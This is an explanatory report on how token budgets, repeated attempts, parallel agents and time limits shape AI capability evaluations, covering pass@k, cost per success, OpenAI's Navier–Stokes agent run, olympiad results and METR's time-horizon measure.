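In one example, the model had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. Its reasoning then included doubts about the count, and by 8,000 tokens it had changed the answer to 198. On another set of problems, graded by difficulty, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest. A single budget for a whole test can therefore be too large for some questions and too small for others.

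The study is weak evidence about how much harm overthinking does. A drop of 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. Zhou and colleagues also count how often the DeepSeek model changed its answers, but these counts don't fit the scores. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, far more than the fall in accuracy.

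The effect is probably real. McFadyen and colleagues found that models working without feedback on HealthBench often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Their capability curves don't show this because they track the best answer so far.

### Cost per success

A larger budget makes failures more expensive as well as making success more likely. Cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed for cyber tests, takes account of both. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and successes and failures have average costs *C*ₛ and *C*𝒻, then

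cost per success = *C*ₛ + *C*𝒻 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones because the agent keeps going until it runs out of budget. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one. Suppose a successful attempt costs $5 and a failed one $10. At a success rate of 50%, each success costs $15 on average, including failed attempts. At 5%, it costs $195, of which $190 is spent on failures.

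With a tiny budget, hardly any attempts succeed, so the number of tokens used per success is very high. That number falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their harder tasks, and AISI suggests choosing a budget near the point where the number of tokens per success is lowest.

Choosing the spending limit that gives the best value makes sense for someone buying work, but it can lead an evaluator to stop too soon. With DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the average cost per solved task from $1.03 to $1.45. The additional solutions cost about $4.60 each, which an attacker with a valuable target would gladly pay. The lower limit was better value, but a test that stopped there would have missed the model's solutions to about a tenth of the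 benchmark.

### Managing a budget as a skill

An agent that knows its budget can plan how to use it. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this with jobs such as labelling millions of product listings. The agent had 5 million weighted tokens and ten hours, and could check how much of each it had left. Labelling the listings one at a time would have far exceeded this budget, so the agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program, and apply it to the whole list.

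The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs for using up their tokens, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples through separate calls to the model, and soon ran out of tokens.

Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without stopping them at the limit. Some improved greatly. Opus 5's score on a test of recognising AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. But most results across the 60 runs were still clearly worse than the same models' results when they answered questions one at a time. Bad planning hurt performance even when models had tokens to spare. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first 49 lines of a file with millions, treated them as the whole task, and finished with almost 99% of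 its budget unused.

A model can't see how many tokens it has used unless the harness includes the count in its input, and some harnesses don't. When Li and colleagues added a running notice of tokens used, the share of runs that hit the token limit fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16.

Telling an agent its token budget makes planning part of what the test measures, as a chess clock does. If the agent doesn't know its budget, the test measures only how far it happened to get before the cut-off. Both kinds of test can be useful, but a model may rank differently in each, so evaluators need to report what they told the agent about its budget.

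### Whether a budget is large enough

AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, the point at which a model's reach stops rising with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use a simpler check based on the last doubling of the budget *B*:

slope = (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope of the curve is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as flat if its slope is below 1, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 41.5% with 10 million, the slope is about 5, so 10 million tokens is not enough.

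By this standard, all ten models' curves on the CTFs were still rising at 50 million tokens, and so were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off before the usual 16,000 tokens. The standard is very sensitive when there are few tasks. On FrontierMath, for example, each model made 60 attempts per condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and makes the curve count as rising.

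A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, so evaluators also need to look at how the failed attempts ended. Without feedback, 94% of FrontierMath attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 6% because it ran out of tokens. More tokens alone would have changed little there, but a different harness might have made a difference. On TerminalBench, 34% of attempts ran out of tokens. Attempts can also reach a message or time limit before the token limit, or fail because the task is broken. Seah and colleagues found a task whose instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

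Published results often leave out the information needed for these checks. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported scores on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no time limit and 57 mentioned no cap on turns.

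## Many attempts and many copies at once

A token budget limits one attempt, but it doesn't stop anyone from making a hundred attempts. Evaluators measure what the extra attempts achieve with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a whole benchmark, pass@*k* is the average of this figure over all the tasks. The attempts can run one after another or all at once on separate copies of the model. The chance of success is the same either way, but running them all at once takes less time.

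Nobody knows *p* exactly, so evaluators make *n* attempts at each task and count the successes, *c*. The obvious next step is to put *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*, but this gives too low a figure on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an estimator that is correct on average:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* different attempts, picked at random from the *n*, all failed. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while the obvious method gives 67%.

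### Two benchmarks with the same average

Suppose a model solves 2% of the tasks on each of two benchmarks when it tries every task once. On the first benchmark, it has a 2% chance of solving each task. On the second, it has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per task | 2% chance on every task | 4% chance on half, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
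| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Scores on the two benchmarks are nearly the same after ten attempts but very different after a hundred. On the second, the model soon solves every task it has any chance on, so further attempts don't raise its score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove in general that pass@*k* rises towards the share of tasks on which the model has some chance as attempts increase. They also prove that, for a given average chance of success, pass@*k* is always lower when the chances are uneven across tasks.

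Extra attempts make success likely on tasks the model already solves occasionally, provided that someone can tell which attempt succeeded, but they don't improve any of the model's decisions.

### What repeated attempts have achieved

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models that are now old up to 10,000 attempts per problem.

| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
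|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Faults in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a much weaker model solved more of the software problems than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Pythia-160M is tiny, and some of its success in mathematics was probably luck, since the answers are often short numbers. A working contest program is much harder to produce by luck. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models failed at the contest problems because their training included less code.

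Several attempts with a weak model can also be cheaper than one attempt with a strong model. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the software problems for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But which approach works better depends on the task. When Brown and colleagues gave two sizes of Llama 3 the same amount of computation, the smaller model did better on mathematics by making more attempts, while the larger one almost always did better on programming contests with fewer.

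It is hard to show that a model has no chance of solving a task. Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 contest problems, but a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 10,000 attempts 37% of the time. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce the right one. With a one in a billion chance per attempt, however, it would need about 700 million attempts to have even odds of success. In practice, whether a model can solve a task by repeated attempts depends partly on how many attempts someone can run.

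### Finding an answer and recognising it

A high pass@*k* is useful only to someone who can pick out the successful attempt. When Brown and colleagues increased Llama-3-8B's attempts at each mathematics problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also chose one answer per problem without the answer key, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. With the same increase in attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems correct.

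Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving as attempts increase. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have an 89% chance of including the right answer, but as attempts increase, that wrong answer becomes increasingly certain to win the vote. Bay and Yearick calculate that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts, after which more attempts add cost and can make the result worse.

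Newer models may be better at choosing among answers. The AISI study of token budgets found that models often do worse if only their first or last answer counts. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues had a language model choose among the answers instead, which recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Programmers can run tests on each attempt and keep the first one that passes, but tests sometimes pass faulty code. If an attempt is correct with probability *c*, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability *f*, then someone who keeps trying until an attempt passes will end up with a correct one with probability

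*c* / (*c* + *f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If *c* is 10% and *f* is 5%, the accepted program is correct two-thirds of the time, however many attempts it took. A model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would still do better.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked them with a much larger set of tests. More of the accepted programs were wrong when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even unlimited attempts could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

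Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that was accepted. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and on harder tasks a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, it was sometimes best not to use a weak model. The models and tasks are old, so these numbers may not apply today, but the limit applies to any checker that accepts wrong answers. A program that checks formal proofs avoids the problem because it accepts only valid ones.

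Evaluators' own graders can also accept wrong answers. If a grader accepts 2% of incorrect answers, a model that fails ten times still has an 18% chance of getting credit. McFadyen and colleagues used a small language model to grade two of their benchmarks, so they had stronger models regrade a sample. They concluded that grading errors did not explain the large gains they had found from multiple attempts.

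### Predicting a thousand attempts from sixteen

Thousands of attempts per task are expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the result from a few. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that *n* attempts per task generally can't determine pass@*k* for any *k* above *n*, no matter how many tasks there are. For example, the two benchmarks with a 2% average both score 2% with one attempt at each task, and adding more tasks of the same kinds won't distinguish them.

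The failure rate after many attempts can be very uncertain when it is estimated from only a few. If a share *R* of tasks is still unsolved after *n* attempts each, the share unsolved after a larger number *k* is somewhere between *R*^(*k*/*n*) and *R*. With 60% unsolved after 10 attempts, anything from 0.6% to 60% could be unsolved after 100. Knowing how many attempts succeeded on each task narrows this range, but not always by much. Singh and Singh reanalysed four sets of results from Brown and colleagues as if there had been only 16 attempts per task. Among the failure rates after 1,000 attempts that fitted the data, the highest was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark.

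Forecasts therefore need an assumption about how many tasks are very hard but not impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) shows that the overall failure rate can fall slowly with more attempts even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially, because the hardest tasks make up a growing share of the failures. How slowly it falls depends on how the tasks' success chances are distributed near zero, and a short test gives little information about that.

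More attempts at the same tasks, on the other hand, do little to make an average score more precise. Some tasks are easier than others, so two attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* attempts at a task are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth only about ten. Evaluators therefore need more tasks to measure average performance precisely, and more attempts per task to learn what persistence can achieve.

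### One long attempt or ten short ones

With a fixed total budget, making more attempts means making each one shorter. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of it. They reused the runs from their main study and counted only the successes that came early enough to fit each attempt's budget. The table shows averages across six models at the largest budget tested. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which ten short attempts began to do better than one long one.

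| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Tokens at which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

On the three benchmarks where models use tools and build on earlier steps, one long attempt was better than several short ones at most budgets. A short attempt at such a task may end before the model has made useful progress. Models can answer the questions in HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam quickly, so splitting the budget does little harm and gives them more chances to get the answer right.

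As with the capability curves, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, even if a user couldn't tell which one was, so much of the gain on these two benchmarks would probably disappear in ordinary use.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, though with only six models the trend is uncertain. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues think newer models make better use of a long attempt. Newer models also solve more tasks with a single attempt, so fewer tasks remain for the other nine attempts to solve.

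### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

These comparisons treat attempts as independent, but copies of a model can also work together. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verified it. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether smooth flows could break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000.

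OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth, while others looked for one that breaks down.

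The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to find a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also replaced the model with a further-trained version during the run.

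The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The real total was probably lower, because many agents joined late. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in a form that Lean could check.

Agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent each other 2.7 million messages. That averages about 41 tokens a second and one message every 20 minutes for each of 10,000 agents over 88 hours. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices.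 At the same rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

Throughput clearly mattered. A single agent writing at that pace would have needed about a century to produce as much text. With thousands of agents, OpenAI could pursue opposite answers and try many methods at once, and a proof checker could confirm a success. These conditions are close to ideal for making many attempts.

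These agents shared partial results, so their work differed from 10,000 independent attempts. A group might solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, however often they tried. If so, pass@*k* for a single agent would underestimate what many copies can do. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with agents that worked separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the cooperation helped.

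The Euler result is better evidence of strategic competence, because it took only about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI also describes the model as significantly more capable than Astra. Running many agents was not enough by itself to solve the other Millennium problems in the same week, although OpenAI moved agents off those problems before they had a full chance.

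The agents also started from a promising approach that others had found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced breakdowns by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the outside force in their solutions was not smooth. The remaining step was to make it smooth, which still required a great deal of skill.

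Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

Both strategic competence and throughput therefore contributed to the proof, but we can't tell from the published evidence how much each contributed. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same starting material and vary the number of agents, then repeat the run with 10,000 agents running an older model, such as Astra. If 100 agents running the new model also found the proof, given more time, the larger number of agents would mainly have saved time. If 10,000 agents running Astra also found it, the new model's better decisions would not have been essential.

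## Wall-clock limits and comparisons in human time

OpenAI's 10,000 agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours, but a mathematician with the same 88 hours could have done only one person's work. Equal wall-clock time doesn't provide equal resources, because a company can run many copies of a system at once.

If *n* copies of a model each write *r* tokens a second for *T* seconds, together they write

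*n* × *r* × *T* tokens

A wall-clock limit fixes only the elapsed time, *T*. At 50 tokens a second, one copy of a model writes 810,000 tokens in four and a half hours, and a thousand copies write 810 million. The limit does restrict the length of a single line of reasoning, because a model writes tokens one at a time, but a developer with faster chips can fit a longer one into the same time.

### Olympiad medals

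The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students. They work alone on six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. That allows an average of 90 minutes per problem.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points, which is a silver-medal score one point short of gold. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, which is 48 times the average of 1.5 hours that students have per problem. People had also translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand.

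The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that human competitors with that much time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*). He still thought the result was well beyond what earlier theorem-proving programs could do, and he expected solving times to come down.

Solving times fell within a year. In 2025, Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini that read the official problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's time limit (Google DeepMind, 2025). It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35 within the limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. About 10% of the human entrants won gold that year.

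Keeping to the students' time limit removed the most obvious objection to the 2024 result, but it didn't make the contest equal. Google DeepMind said its 2025 system explored several possible solutions in parallel and combined them. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compared the common practice of generating many solutions and submitting the best to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they had used.

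In a series of Mastodon posts in July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao asked readers to imagine an International Mathematical Olympiad team leader who changes the rules for six students. The leader might give them several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computers and textbooks. The students might all work on the same problem and share their progress. The leader might submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. Tao wrote that students who would not reach bronze under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these changes.

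One of his examples shows why a wall-clock limit is not enough. The students get the usual four and a half hours, but they spend them inside an expensive machine in which months or years go by. An invigilator outside would see nothing wrong. A fast model running on many processors is in much the same position, and its developer can truthfully report that the model kept to the time limit.

### Programming contests

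Programming contests often limit submissions as well as time, which makes the effect of extra attempts easier to see. In September 2024, OpenAI reported results for a version of its o1 model on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. The model wrote many more than 50 programs per problem, and OpenAI's software chose which to submit.

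| Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
| 50 | With a selection strategy | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection strategy | 362 |

When OpenAI lifted the limit on submissions, the same model's score rose from 213, about average for the human contestants, to above the gold-medal threshold. Choosing well among its programs added 57 points, which reflects something closer to strategic competence, but the much larger gain came from throughput.

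The finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for universities, limit human throughput in an unusual way by making the three members of each team share one computer for five hours. In 2025, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and Google's solved 10, while the best human team solved 11. Neither AI system had to work under the shared-computer limit. OpenAI's perfect score shows that its system could solve problems of this difficulty in five hours, but not how it would have ranked if each entrant had been limited to the same amount of work.

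### RE-Bench and the length of the test

Changing the time limit can also reverse a ranking. METR's *RE-Bench* paper (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems whose solutions can always be improved. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. On METR's scale, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance scores 1. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong one in 24%.

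METR then compared the best agents with the experts under three time budgets per problem:

| Total time | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

For people, a 32-hour budget meant taking the best of four eight-hour attempts, usually by different experts. The agents evidently gained more from starting over than from continuing, since they did best when METR split their time into short runs and kept the best result. Depending on the agent, 32 hours allowed 64 half-hour runs or 16 two-hour runs.

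The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast episode about the benchmark, attributes the reversal to differences in how the human experts and the agents worked. The experts needed time to understand a problem and achieved little in the first two hours, but then kept improving. The agents made progress almost at once but later got stuck in loops. METR also found that the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts.

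The agents' lead at two hours therefore owed much to speed. With more time, the experts' ability to learn from earlier results probably mattered more. The agents would have looked like far better engineers than the experts in a two-hour test and far worse ones in a 32-hour test. The agents used models from 2024, so the time at which the experts overtook them is now only of historical interest.

### How to calculate a time horizon

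Human time can also be used to measure how difficult a task is. Alexander Wei of OpenAI used it this way when he described his company's IMO result to Scientific American. Someone very good at mathematics needs a second or two for a primary-school problem, about 10 minutes for an AIME problem and 90 minutes for an IMO problem. As models improved, they progressed to problems that take people longer.

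METR turned the idea into a measure called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding an error in the input to a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours.

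They then paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and recorded how long each attempt took. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (for two times, the square root of their product). For 21 tasks that no one had timed, the researchers used their own estimates.

Next, each AI agent attempted every task about eight times, and the researchers marked each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, an agent succeeded if it reached a level set by human performance. The last step was to fit a curve to each agent's results:

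P(success) = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when *x* is zero. That happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 100 minutes and β of 0.86, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success rate |
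|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 50 minutes | 64% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 200 minutes | 36% |
| 500 minutes | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Horizons doubled about every 207 days between GPT-2 and o3.

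The formula does not include the time the AI takes. Two agents that succeed equally often on the same tasks have the same time horizon, even if one finishes each task in five minutes and the other needs a day. A two-hour horizon means that a model can replace two hours of human labour half the time, and when it succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, later published a list of limitations for METR, which begins with the misunderstanding that the horizon is how long a model can work alone.

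The time horizon is a better guide to strategic competence than a race is, because it leaves out the AI's own time. It is also based on the success rate of single attempts, so running more copies doesn't raise it. But an agent can still try many things quickly within an attempt, and the result depends on how much computation the agent may use. AISI found that larger token budgets lengthened the time horizons it measured on cyber tasks.

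Kwa and colleagues also compared samples of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but the drop in repetition suggests that newer models had become better at changing their approach, not just faster.

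### Problems with measuring difficulty in human time

Human completion times depend heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software problems as the people who maintained the code. The maintainers already knew the code, so they weren't necessarily better programmers. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore replace about two hours of work by a skilled outsider, which someone familiar with the project might finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

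Difficulty for an AI also does not rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady rise. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

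METR averages only the successful human times, but if someone gives up on a task after ten hours, the task probably takes people longer than the successes alone suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. Systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that lengthens every task by the same proportion raises all the horizons together without changing their growth rate. But if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

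METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Kwa says in his list that he doesn't know whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that small differences between leading models mean little.

He also warns against applying a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. Horizons in mathematics were about as long as those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

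Some of his other limitations concern reliability. Certain jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and a 50% horizon reveals little about those. Even the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, because METR reads it off the same curve. In the formula above,

80% horizon = *h* × 4^(−1/β)

Suppose the agent with the 100-minute horizon improves only on very long tasks. The fitted curve flattens, and perhaps *h* rises to 150 minutes while β falls to 0.6. The 80% horizon then drops from 20 minutes to 15, although the agent hasn't become worse at any task.

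According to Kwa, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

Very long horizons raise a different difficulty because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR had no tasks that could test this.

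### METR's results in November 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks, most of which took human contractors eight hours or less, had become too easy for leading models, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that succeeds at nearly every task produces too few failures to show where its limit is.

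Longer tasks solve this problem but are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's results from a new set of longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the trend up to early 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. However, the human times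 for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the working-week figure is less certain than the evidence of rapid improvement.

Models did worse on work that depends on judgement and gives no quick sign of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests, based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

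Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". But there are few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

Training may explain part of the gap. Developers train models extensively on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, because they can reward correct answers automatically. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward, because its value may not be clear for months. Checkable tasks also suit fast agents, because extra attempts, like extra tokens, help most when the agent can check the results.

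In the same week, OpenAI reported a similar gap between its models' results on METR's original tasks and on real work its employees had assigned. The investor Ramez Naam then estimated time horizons from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Faisal, Naam's 80% horizons for real work were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were about 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times as long.

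Judgement alone probably doesn't explain differences that large. Employees work quickly on code they already know, so the same job may count as a much shorter task at Google than with METR's contractors. If the companies measured task length by how long their own staff would take, the gap of 5 to 18 times between maintainers and contractors could explain a good part of the difference.

### Holding human time fixed

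A time horizon doesn't show how much faster a person works with an AI's help. Kwa explains that calculating this speed-up would require knowing how long the person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and coding by hand. METR has tried to measure the speed-up directly, but people's growing use of AI has made this harder.

In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, experienced software developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. A second experiment began that August with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who expected the most help from it may have been the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which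 may have changed who took part.

Becker and colleagues also concluded that they could not rely on the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks and spends an hour moving between them, each task takes an hour by the clock but only about 20 minutes of the developer's attention.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these difficulties. All participants tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

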